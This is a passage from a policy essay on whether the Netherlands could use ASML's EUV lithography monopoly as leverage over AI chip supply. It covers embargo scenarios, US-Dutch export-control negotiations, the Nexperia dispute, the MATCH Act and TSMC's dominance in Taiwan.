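A competitor would now need much more than the patents. Estimates of the cost of developing EUV run to tens of billions of dollars, and ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development across all its products in 2025. Engineers can learn some of the necessary skills only through practice, and Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the nozzle in the light source.

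Canon has invested for years in nanoimprint, which presses a pattern onto the wafer with a stamp and needs no EUV light. The stamps must carry extremely small features without wearing out, and Dylan reports that nobody has solved this problem. Analysts therefore don't expect nanoimprint to soon replace EUV for the most advanced chips.

China is trying to build its own EUV machines. *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, found no company in China or anywhere else that could match the resolution or speed of ASML's equipment. A Chinese machine would have a limited effect on Dutch leverage, because the Netherlands has barred EUV exports to China since 2019 and so has no EUV sales there to cut off. TSMC would also find it politically difficult to print American AI chips on Chinese machines.

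Chipmakers already use repeated DUV exposure, or multi-patterning, as a substitute. They divide a dense pattern into two, three or four coarser ones and print them in turn on the same layer. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, sold 7-nanometre chips made this way in 2022. (The number names a generation of technology, not the size of any particular part of the chip.) Making such a chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and SMIC has to repeat roughly a dozen of the most critical ones.

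The extra exposures are expensive. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as many machine-hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. SMIC's 5-nanometre process reportedly costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, and as few as 20% of the chips work. Fedasiuk and Torres still expect China's several hundred DUV machines to meet Huawei's target of 1.6 million AI processor dies (the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in 2026. They argue for tighter export controls, which gives them a reason to emphasise what China can do, but they also put its capacity at only 1–2% of the American-led industry's.

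TSMC and Samsung could use the same method during an embargo. They would need more DUV machines to do it on a large scale, and ASML supplies about 90% of the immersion type. If the Dutch government withheld those too, the chipmakers would have to rely on Nikon, the only other supplier, or reassign machines they already use to print other layers.

### Who buys the machines

Published figures for ASML's output of EUV machines range from about 40 to about 70 a year. According to the *Financial performance* section of its annual report, ASML sold 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, four of the latter High-NA. Dylan's figure of around 70 is closer to ASML's capacity for 2026 than to its sales in a completed year. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put capacity for 2026 at around 65 standard machines. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would raise capacity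 to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

ASML's EUV machines brought in €11.6 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, or about €240 million each. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts the price at €170–200 million for a standard machine and about €350 million for a High-NA one. The standard price looks out of date, because if the four High-NA machines cost €350 million each, the other 44 must have averaged about €230 million.

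ASML's breakdown of sales by country covers all its products and services. Since China cannot buy EUV machines, leaving China out gives a better, though still rough, idea of where those machines go. The American figure below is based on revenue in ASML's 2025 tax report.

| Location of customers | Share of ASML's 2025 sales | Share with China left out |
|---|---|---|
| China | 29.1% | – |
| Taiwan | 25.5% | 36% |
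| South Korea | 25.0% | 35% |
| United States | about 12.5% | 18% |
| Elsewhere | about 8% | 11% |

If EUV sales were distributed as in the last column, customers in Taiwan and South Korea took about 34 of the 48 machines in 2025, and customers in the United States took eight or nine. One customer, almost certainly TSMC, accounted for 23.9% of ASML's total revenue.

Nvidia and the companies that develop AI models don't buy lithography machines. An embargo on deliveries to the United States would mainly affect Intel and other companies with factories there, and TSMC would still make most of the world's AI processors in Taiwan. The Dutch government would have to stop deliveries to Taiwan to reduce the supply of those processors, and to South Korea to reduce the supply of the memory they use, though neither country would have done anything to provoke this.

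An embargo on American factories would also cost ASML far less than one on Taiwan and South Korea. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the company expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in both 2027 and 2028. ASML could therefore sell most of the machines intended for American factories to other buyers. It could not do the same with the machines for Taiwan and South Korea, which together provide half its revenue. An embargo on those two countries would be ruinous for ASML if it lasted, yet it is the only one of the two that would have much effect on AI.

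### From a stopped delivery to fewer AI chips

Suppose the Netherlands stopped all EUV deliveries at the beginning of 2027. A rough estimate of the effect needs some assumptions:

- Chipmakers have 300 EUV machines, counting those that have only just arrived. This is a round number chosen for the example. ASML sold 92 in 2024 and 2025 alone.
- Without the embargo, ASML would have delivered 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, evenly through each year.
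- A new machine needs six months for installation and testing. This is also an assumption, and a new factory could take much longer to reach full production.
- A wafer then takes six months to become finished chips, the upper end of ASML's range.
- All machines are equally productive.

The last machines to arrive before the embargo would start printing in mid-2027, and their first chips would be ready at the end of that year. Output would therefore keep growing for twelve months just as it would have without the embargo. After that it would level off, and the shortfall would widen.

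| Time since deliveries stopped | Machines missing from production | Shortfall in output |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0 | 0% |
| 18 months | about 42 | 12% |
| 24 months | 85 | 22% |
| 36 months | 195 | 39% |

The 24-month figure, for example, is 85 missing machines out of the 385 that would have been contributing. The number of machines already installed doesn't change the shortfall much. It would be 25% with 250 installed and 18% with 400. The delay for installation and ramp-up matters more, because if it were eighteen months instead of six, every row would come a year later.

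Treating the machines as equal probably understates the shortfall, because new ones are faster. ASML's current standard model handles 37% more wafers an hour than its predecessor. But if chipmakers were short of something else, such as memory or packaging, some of the missing machines would have made no difference.

AI companies might also avoid much of the shortage by paying more for chips. Suppose AI processors and their memory used a third of EUV capacity at the start, equivalent to 100 machines, and would have used all 85 new machines. After two years, chipmakers could still give AI the full 185 machines' worth of capacity, but only by cutting the capacity for phones, personal computers and everything else from 200 machines to 115. They probably wouldn't go that far, but AI companies have a lot of money to spend on chips, so an embargo aimed at them could hurt phone buyers first.

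The US government took eighteen days to lift its order against Anthropic's models in June 2026. A Dutch embargo imposed in response would not have reduced the US chip supply by then. Investors and chipmakers would have foreseen the shortage and reacted sooner, and their complaints might have reached Washington within days. But if Washington decided to wait, the Dutch government would have to endure retaliation for about a year before chip output fell.

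In the previous section's invented example, the leader's losses fell each year as it found substitutes. Under an EUV embargo, the losses would start small and grow for as long as nobody else could build the machines. This makes an embargo better suited to slowing the growth of computing power over several years than to winning a quick dispute about access.

### Withdrawing parts, software and engineers

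ASML could affect chip production much sooner if it stopped servicing the machines it has already sold. It employs about 10,000 customer support staff, who work around the clock at chipmakers' factories. Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its revenue. The machines also run on ASML's software, which uses measurements of finished layers to correct the next exposures. Without these corrections, more chips would be defective.

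Upgrades would be the easiest thing to withhold. They can make an older EUV machine faster without the customer buying a new one, and chipmakers short of capacity want them badly. In an interview about the second quarter of 2026, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that revenue from installed machines was €300 million higher than expected, largely because of demand for upgrades. Refusing them would not reduce current output, but it would remove one of the quickest ways to increase it.

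Refusing maintenance would be far more drastic. Fedasiuk and Torres report that DUV machines in China need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own staff. If EUV machines had a similar schedule and each stopped as soon as its maintenance was due, half of them would be idle after three months. This is a worst case, because chipmakers have their own engineers and could stock spare parts and take others from idle machines. ASML also acknowledges that customers might do more of the servicing themselves or hire another company.

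However, if the 300 machines in the example lost even a tenth of their output, chipmakers would quickly lose the equivalent of 30 machines. An embargo on new deliveries would take about sixteen months to have the same effect.

The speed makes this threat both stronger and more dangerous. Chipmakers would lose production they already had, including chips for cars, phones and hospitals, and they would worry about a repeat whenever they bought another ASML machine. ASML also has EUV support engineers in Chandler, Arizona, and a training academy in nearby Phoenix, and the US government would presumably try to keep them working whatever the Dutch government decided.

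Withholding maintenance is one of the few threats the Netherlands can still make against China. Chinese chipmakers rely on ASML's DUV machines to make their best AI processors, and Fedasiuk and Torres warn that the machines could run indefinitely if servicing continues. Ending maintenance would put at risk ASML's business in China, which provided 29.1% of its revenue in 2025.

### What ASML needs from the United States and Germany

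About 80% of the cost of ASML's materials and parts goes to outside suppliers, many of which are the only source of what they make. The most important American and German contributions are these:

| What ASML needs | Who provides it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light source | Cymer, an ASML subsidiary | San Diego, California |
| Research and manufacturing | ASML's largest research site outside Europe | Wilton, Connecticut |
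| Electron-beam tools for finding defects | HMI, owned by ASML | San Jose, California |
| Licence to make EUV machines | US Department of Energy | United States |
| Chips, and the software used to design them | American companies | United States |
| Mirrors and other optics | Carl Zeiss SMT | Germany |
| Lasers for the light source | Trumpf | Germany |

ASML owns the Californian businesses, but they and their employees are subject to American law. About a fifth of ASML's research staff work in the United States. Washington already controls some of what they do, because foreign engineers need American licences to work on certain technology, and ASML finds these licences increasingly hard to get. The Department of Energy's licence may matter less than it used to, because patents generally last 20 years and those from the 1990s have probably expired.

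The United States could stop ASML from building EUV machines by holding back light sources made in San Diego. That would be an odd response to a Dutch embargo, because it would prolong the shortage Washington wanted to end. The San Diego plant might be more useful for maintaining existing machines. If the Dutch government stopped the supply of spare parts, American officials could try to have the plant send light-source components directly to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Arizona. Those components would keep the light source running, which is one of the most troublesome parts of the machine, but factories would still lack support for the mirrors, wafer-handling equipment and software.

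Germany's position is at least as strong. Zeiss is the only supplier of ASML's optics, and its production limits how many machines ASML can build. If Zeiss stopped supplying it for long, ASML warns, it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Trumpf's lasers would also be hard to replace, since Dylan reports that only Cymer and Trumpf together can build the light source. The Dutch government could impose an embargo without asking Berlin, but Zeiss and Trumpf would lose orders. If Germany objected, it could threaten to withhold optics and lasers from ASML, just as the Netherlands was withholding machines from chipmakers.

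## What the Netherlands has gained from controlling ASML's exports

The Dutch government has used its licensing powers on ASML's sales to China, mostly because Washington asked it to. It has never publicly threatened to withhold the company's machines from the United States or its allies. The Dutch and American governments wanted slightly different things, so their negotiations offer some evidence of how far a chokepoint helps a middle power resist a much stronger ally.

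### Restrictions on sales to China, 2019–2024

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government blocked those exports under American pressure. Sanne van der Lugt, a China specialist at the LeidenAsiaCentre, told Innovation Origins that the agreement left ASML free to sell China its older DUV machines, because nobody could make the most advanced chips with them. If she is right, the agreement lasted about four years. In 2022 SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made on DUV machines, and Washington wanted to restrict those machines too.

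In October 2022 the United States put export controls on eleven types of American equipment used to make advanced chips, then pressed its allies to adopt equivalent rules. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, said in November that Washington could not simply impose changes on the Netherlands, "because the Americans need us too." President Biden raised the subject with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, at the White House in January 2023. Later that month Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached a deal with the Dutch.

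Neither government published the export controls deal. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that some Dutch changes might never become public, because a government can become stricter about granting licences without announcing it. Outsiders therefore know the public steps the Netherlands took after the deal, but not everything it asked for or received.

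The Dutch rules of June 2023 required licences for ASML's best DUV immersion machines, as judged by overlay, a measure of how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with the one beneath it. In October 2023 the United States applied its own rule to somewhat less accurate machines that the Dutch had left out. The Netherlands added those machines to its list in September 2024, and the American rule then stopped applying to them.

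| Date | Government | Overlay | ASML models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Netherlands | 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i |
| October 2023 | United States | more than 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i and 1980i, if the buyer would use them for advanced chips |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | more than 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | the same two models, now under Dutch licence |

In December 2024 the United States used its foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to control ASML machines sent to China from third countries. It exempted direct exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which by then had comparable controls.

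ASML kept selling to China throughout. Licences that the Dutch government issued in September 2023 let it ship even the restricted models until January 2024, and it reportedly sent 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's DUV immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024, according to Dylan. Dutch diplomacy does not explain the whole increase, because Chinese chipmakers had good reason to buy early once they knew restrictions were coming. But if Washington had imposed its own rule in January 2023, ASML would probably have lost many of these sales.

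### How American law applies to a Dutch machine

American export law can cover a machine that ASML assembles in Veldhoven and sells to a factory in Shanghai, even if the machine never enters the United States. The law can apply because of what the machine contains or how ASML and its suppliers made it.

The test for contents is called *de minimis*, a legal term for something too small to matter. American controls normally apply to a foreign product bound for China only if controlled American parts, software and technology make up more than 25% of its value. In an invented example, a DUV machine that costs €60 million and contains €9 million of such parts has an American share of 15%, so ASML doesn't need an American licence.

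In October 2023 the United States lowered this threshold to 0% for the machines in the second row of the table, so one controlled American component was enough to require a licence. The rule exempted machines that the exporting country already controlled itself, so the Netherlands could end American authority over these models by restricting them under Dutch law.

The FDPR doesn't depend on the value of American parts at all. It reaches a Dutch machine in four steps:

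1. ASML or its suppliers use American technology or software to make the machine or something inside it, such as a chip.
2. The US Commerce Department writes a rule covering that type of machine and naming the destinations or buyers it wants to restrict.
3. Anyone who sends such a machine to one of those destinations or buyers needs an American licence, even if the machine travels between two foreign countries.
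4. If ASML ships without a licence, the United States can fine it, or stop American companies from supplying it.

ASML's machines easily pass the first step because they contain American-designed chips and other American parts. One of the December 2024 rules covers chipmaking equipment in general. The other, called FN5, covers sales to Chinese companies identified by a footnote in the American blacklist.

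The fourth step is why a company outside the United States obeys. A Dutch firm with no American staff, suppliers or customers might risk disobeying, but ASML has all three.

Washington can restrict a Dutch machine without Dutch consent, but consent is still useful. Dutch officials have direct authority over ASML's headquarters, and a company is less likely to look for loopholes when its own government agrees with the rule. According to an analysis carried by The Republic of Agora (2025), the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all control important chokepoints, and American controls depend on these allies adopting their own restrictions or on American rules that cover them.

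### What former officials told Dylan

Dylan asked senior former Dutch and American officials whether the Netherlands would have restricted DUV machines on the same timetable without American pressure. Their responses, which Dylan coded and counted, suggested that it would not have. A former American official said that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". Dutch policy towards China had been hardening, but it focused on reducing reliance on Chinese imports, and restricting exports would hurt ASML and its many European suppliers.

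The Dutch arguably got something for agreeing to restrict ASML's exports. The United States had restricted its own companies first, and Lam Research, an American toolmaker, suffered most. The American restrictions also dealt with an old Dutch complaint that Chinese factories were using American etching and deposition tools to compensate for their lack of EUV machines. Alan Estevez, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, said in October 2022 that allies wanted the Americans to have "skin in the game", and called the new controls a "down payment". One of Dylan's interviewees described them as a bet that the Dutch would agree quickly.

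The Dutch also gained time. About five months passed between the deal and the Dutch rules, and ASML kept shipping restricted models for roughly six months after that. Dylan suggests that even the zero de minimis rule may have suited the Dutch government in one respect, because the government could tell Beijing that Washington had forced it to act.

The interviewees attributed this only partly to ASML. They also mentioned a small group of Dutch officials who could competently discuss technical questions, the personal attention of Rutte and the Dutch national security adviser, and close cooperation between the government and the company. Dylan describes the government and ASML joining calls and negotiating with the Americans together, but Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive at the time, said the company had no representatives at the talks (Fortune, 2023). They may have been describing different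 meetings.

Dylan nevertheless concludes that ASML by itself gave the Dutch little leverage. The United States would not have imposed the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed the timetable in January 2023, so the wait for the Dutch rules was planned. The extra shipments ended soon after American officials learned of them. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, raised the shipments with Wennink in November 2023, and the Dutch government revoked its licences for two of the restricted models in January 2024.

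The shipments may not have been a Dutch negotiating success. It looks more like ASML took advantage of a gap between the Dutch and American governments than like the Dutch government used ASML for leverage. The number of DUV machines ASML had sold to China surprised the Dutch government, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink. A former American official recalled that the Dutch commitment had somehow been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced".

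Dylan's strongest evidence concerns the FDPR, which the Biden administration could have used from the beginning. One official called it a "pistol on the table". Dylan found that the administration waited mainly because it had promised to repair alliances and preferred to persuade its allies. Some officials had also worried that allies would design American components out of their products, which would weaken future American controls. No former American official mentioned fearing Dutch retaliation, and many thought in hindsight that they should have pushed harder or moved sooner.

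Dylan explains this with Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the ability to shape the framework within which others must act. American companies' dominance in chips let Washington write rules for a Dutch company. The Dutch had no similar power that they were prepared to use over American companies.

Some of Dylan's points are weaker evidence against Dutch leverage than they first appear. A timetable agreed in advance can still be a concession, and the delay that some American officials now regret benefited the Netherlands. The US could also have imposed its October 2022 controls before any allied restrictions because the Dutch and others insisted on it, even if the controls served American interests.

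The officials' silence about retaliation is harder to explain away. The interviews suggest that ASML's presence in the Netherlands did not automatically make Washington cautious. But the Dutch never threatened to retaliate, so the interviews can't show what Washington would have done if Rutte had announced that TSMC's next machines depended on the outcome.

The study has other weaknesses. Dylan's post previews a longer paper and does not state how many people took part. Participants were recalling events from several years earlier, and American officials might prefer to remember their restraint as generosity. These officials also worked for a president who put unusual weight on alliances. An American government with other priorities might decide differently, and it may be less able to negotiate. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that the American export-control agency has lost many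 staff, including people who had negotiated earlier deals, and has much less contact with foreign governments.

### Nexperia and Chinese retaliation

The Netherlands also has to consider how China will respond. In the autumn of 2025 it had a serious dispute with Beijing over Nexperia, a Nijmegen company that makes cheap, simple chips for cars and electronics. Nexperia has nothing to do with lithography, but the dispute helps in judging how well the Netherlands can withstand retaliation.

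Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, is a Chinese company on the American blacklist. On 29 September 2025 the US Affiliates Rule extended the blacklist's restrictions to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. It let him block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management. The government feared that the company's technology and production would end up in China. In early October a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng.

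Karremans denied acting on Washington's behalf. But court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to be exempted from the restrictions. The Dutch may have had good reasons of their own to act and still have chosen the timing because of the new American rule.

China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations on 4 October. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but packages about 70% of its chips in China, so the ban stopped most of its finished products from reaching foreign customers. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America.

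The exports resumed after Trump and Xi reached their truce at the end of October, and the White House listed the resumption among China's commitments in that deal. On 19 November Karremans suspended the order, seven weeks after issuing it. The court's measures against Zhang remained in force, and Nexperia's Dutch head office and its Chinese factory continued to dispute wafer supplies and control.

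The Dutch government had found a legal way to intervene very quickly in a private company, something advocates of leverage say European governments lack. It then discovered that China could stop production at car factories across several continents within weeks. Its control over ASML's exports gave it no evident protection. The government could in theory have threatened to stop ASML from maintaining machines in Chinese factories, but there is no public sign that it did. Such a threat would have put about a quarter or more of ASML's revenue at risk to settle a dispute over much cheaper chips.

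Ward-Jackson writes that middle powers have at best "one or two cards to play". China could respond to the Dutch by restricting packaged chips, rare earths or access to its market, and it chose packaged chips, which would cause trouble soonest. The most important negotiation was then between the United States and China.

### The MATCH Act

American critics thought the controls of 2023 and 2024 left out too much. The American Enterprise Institute warned that Chinese AI chips made on DUV machines could reduce American influence over where the world gets its AI infrastructure. CNAS, another Washington think tank, objected in *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026) that ASML could still sell equipment to Chinese chipmakers and service their machines. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, told Secretary of State Marco Rubio in April that ASML planned to begin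 shipping some DUV machines to China as early as the autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

ASML's sales during the months of delay in 2023 were a Dutch gain from the first negotiation, but they contributed to this problem. The machines are still in Chinese factories. They became an American grievance in the second negotiation, and American politicians now want to stop ASML from maintaining them.

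In April 2026 senators from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc 2026). If an ally did not comply, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's equipment. If the bill became law at the end of December and the 150 days began then, allies would have until around the end of May 2027.

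This resembles the period from October 2023 to September 2024, when the Netherlands could end American jurisdiction by copying the American rule. The main difference is that the MATCH Act would set a deadline and limit the Commerce Department's freedom to wait. Sullivan and his colleagues could hold back the FDPR because they valued Dutch cooperation, but their successors would have less room to do so.

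Sources differ on how the bill would affect ASML. Stanciuc reports that it would cover more DUV models and tighten the rules on servicing. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, expects it to effectively end ASML's sales of new machines to China and its servicing of existing ones. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML expected China's share of its sales to fall from 29.1% in 2025 to about 20% in 2026.

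The Netherlands lobbied against the bill for months. By late June, Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice in a short time to discuss it, and Sjoerdsma came out of one meeting mainly irritated (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In July, US lawmakers moved to include the MATCH Act and two other China measures in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In September, the new Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, was still confident of finding a solution with the American government (Nieuws.nl, *Jetten rekent op oplossing voor dreigende restricties ASML* ["Jetten counts on a solution to looming ASML restrictions"], 2026).

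Reiners thought the bill looked unlikely to pass before November, when revelations about Nvidia chips smuggled to China strengthened supporters of tighter controls. The Economist reported that Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had told ASML that an EUV machine might have reached China, and that ASML called this impossible.

The Dutch then became much blunter. On 18 November Stanciuc reported the foreign ministry's view that measures reaching beyond a country's borders were "unacceptable between partners". Eight days later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Quell (2026) adds in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that the cabinet was working with Brussels and preparing for the bill to pass.

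The European Commission supported the Dutch position. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the EU's existing export controls as effective and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026). Šefčovič also insisted that allies should agree on restrictions through consultation. However, EU countries still decide on their own export licences, so the Commission could not take over the Dutch decision.

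In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage Washington wants to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress on 4 December. By then the act had gained the support of Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who had endorsed adding the chip measures to the defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

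On 8 December the outcome was uncertain again. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). But he expected enough support in Congress for further limits on China's access to chip technology, so a delay would not necessarily protect ASML's business in China. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December.

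### Does open refusal change the study's conclusion?

The Dutch government has been more openly defiant in 2026 than Dylan's interviewees remember it being in 2023. One interviewee told Dylan that using ASML as a weapon would require the Dutch to accept far more risk than they had been willing to take. Sjoerdsma's language might suggest that their willingness has changed.

But the Dutch have refused to agree and haven't said what they would do if Washington went ahead. Their public arguments appeal to sovereignty and to American interests. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has similarly warned that restricting sales would encourage Chinese competitors to build their own tools faster. These arguments might convince Congress, but they give it no reason to expect the Netherlands to withhold anything. Senator Gallego's stated concern was the bill's breadth, and he did not cite Dutch retaliation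 as a reason for delay.

If Congress narrows or postpones the bill, it will be hard to tell how much the Dutch contributed. They had been lobbying since at least June, but any of several other factors could matter more than their objections. A scandal in the American chip industry revived the bill, and a crowded legislative calendar may delay it. The bill would also affect Japanese toolmakers, and the White House has tried to keep good relations with Xi.

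If the bill passed and the Dutch government let the 150 days expire without changing its rules, Washington would have to apply American controls against an ally's stated wishes. Reiners notes that the White House would have some discretion over how strictly to enforce them, so it might not apply the toughest provisions. Such leniency would be better evidence of Dutch influence than a postponed vote, though Trump might choose it to avoid angering China.

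ASML could undermine such a test by complying with American law. If the Dutch government allowed it to service a machine in Shanghai and American law prohibited this, ASML would have to weigh the Chinese contract against its American suppliers and staff, and would probably obey the prohibition. The Dutch government would then no longer control whether the machine was serviced, though it would still have the formal right to decide.

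Dylan's conclusion stands for now, but the events of 2026 weaken part of the explanation. Dylan found that American officials had held back mainly because they valued voluntary cooperation. If Congress is willing to override that cooperation, the Dutch have lost some of the protection that made the first negotiation relatively comfortable, and they might have to rely more on ASML itself and on threats they have so far avoided.

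### A place in the negotiations and more pressure

The legal scholars Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) write that ASML gives Europe "great leverage in semiconductor supply chains" and that Europe is "not a powerless bystander". The record since 2019 fits the second claim better than the first. Washington consulted the Netherlands because the Dutch government could license ASML's machines. The Dutch influenced the order and timing of the restrictions, and ASML sold many machines in the meantime. The Dutch government also kept formal control of licensing, which lets it judge individual cases and see what ASML is selling to whom.

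However, the Dutch repeatedly gave way on the main question of what ASML could export. They accepted controls on EUV machines, then on the best DUV machines, and then on older ones. At best, their influence delayed each restriction by months or a few years. Such delays are worth a lot of money to ASML, but they are a modest result for a country that may have the strongest chokepoint in the AI supply chain.

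There is also a good argument that ASML has mainly brought pressure on the Netherlands. Grimberg, writing about Dutch technology with both military and civilian uses, describes a country caught between its most important security partner and one of its most important trading partners. Without ASML, Congress would have little reason to write a law about Dutch exports, and China would have less reason to punish the Netherlands for complying. Reiners thinks that if ASML stopped servicing machines in China, Beijing might punish the Dutch to discourage other countries from siding with Washington.

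These two accounts are compatible, because the same machines gave the Dutch a part in the negotiations and gave both powers a reason to press them. The pressure doesn't mean the Netherlands would be better off without ASML. The company's market value passed $700 billion in June 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, and the country benefits from its profits, jobs and research whether or not Dutch diplomats can use them as leverage. But the evidence counts against the narrower belief that a country's monopoly will make a stronger government back down even if the country makes no threat.

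Dutch controls have nevertheless constrained China, an AI leader. Without EUV machines, Chinese chipmakers spend more to make AI chips and get fewer that work. But the Netherlands imposed these controls at American urging, and since 2022 it has mostly argued for milder ones. If a Dutch government wanted to restrain American AI companies, it would have to act without the United States, whose pressure and legal reach made the controls on China possible.

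## Chip fabrication, memory and materials in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung make the processors and memory for AI data centres, so stopping their deliveries would hurt AI companies much sooner than stopping ASML's would. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection, and the US government spent much of 2025 and 2026 pressing their companies to build factories in the United States.

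### What TSMC does that its rivals can't yet match

Samsung and Intel also have very advanced manufacturing processes. TSMC's advantage lies in making huge numbers of chips with few defects, which matters especially for AI processors because they are so large. A simple estimate of yield, the share of chips that work, is

yield = e<sup>−D × A</sup>

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Suppose a factory has 0.1 defects per square centimetre. About 90% of its 1 cm² phone chips would work, but only 45% of its 8 cm² AI processors. If a rival had twice as many defects, its yield would be 82% for the phone chips and 20% for the AI processors. The rival could still run a decent phone business, but it would need more than twice as many wafers to make the same number of AI processors. Real designs reduce this problem by including spare circuits, so a chip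 with a small defect can often still be sold.

Customers also can't move a finished design from one manufacturer to another. Dan Kim, a former chief economist of the US government's chip subsidy programme, explains in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* that advanced logic chips have no common standard that would let TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the same product. A company that wants two suppliers has to assign each a different chip model.

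TSMC also dominates advanced packaging. Its main method, CoWoS, places the processor and several stacks of memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon with very fine wiring. A mistake at this stage can ruin both a good processor and expensive memory.

TSMC probably makes around nine-tenths of AI processors, though nobody publishes a precise figure. Nvidia, which has 86% of the market, relies on TSMC for nearly all its AI processors, as do AMD and Google. OpenAI also chose TSMC to make its first chip, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. In *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race*, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin (2026), puts the island's share at over 90% of the most advanced chips and roughly 90% of AI servers. Lin wants Taiwan to look indispensable, but these figures are close to independent estimates.

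### The Arizona plants

TSMC's first Arizona factory began mass production in late 2024, using a 4-nanometre process. Kim says its yields are competitive after a difficult start. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan about a year later, which left Arizona two generations behind. Arizona also lacked advanced packaging, so when the factory produced its first wafers of Nvidia's Blackwell processors in October 2025, TSMC had to package them in Taiwan.

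In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its commitment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion and 12 fabrication and packaging plants, according to the US standards agency NIST. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the world's chip manufacturing by the end of his term in January 2029, up from less than 10% in 2024.

This timetable looks unrealistic. The Council on Foreign Relations points to shortages of labour and water, and doubts that the new plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition with China is decided. Suppliers have also been slow to follow TSMC. Some Taiwanese firms told Kim to come back when there was a third factory, because until then it made more sense to export from Taiwan. Meanwhile, TSMC keeps expanding at home. ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026) reports that the company plans 16 more factories in Taiwan, as well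 as packaging plants, and that Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, expects American capacity to stay well below Taiwan's.

The United States therefore can't replace Taiwan this decade, though it might be able to keep its most important computing projects supplied during a crisis. Kim said the government's $39 billion in chip subsidies couldn't end dependence on China and Taiwan, and that even $3 trillion would only "maybe" be enough.

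### The silicon shield

Taiwanese politicians have long hoped that chips would help protect the island from China, which claims it as its territory. Supporters of this idea, known as the silicon shield, argue that China would hesitate to attack because a war would wreck factories that Chinese industry needs, and that the United States would be reluctant to abandon Taiwan because its industry needs them too.

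The first argument has weakened. American rules already stop TSMC from making the most advanced AI processors for Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations says Chinese regulators are considering whether to bar companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chipmakers, which suggests that Beijing expects to manage without Taiwan's chipmakers. The Council also argues that Beijing wants unification regardless of the economic benefits. A war would do enormous damage to China's trade even if Taiwan made no chips.

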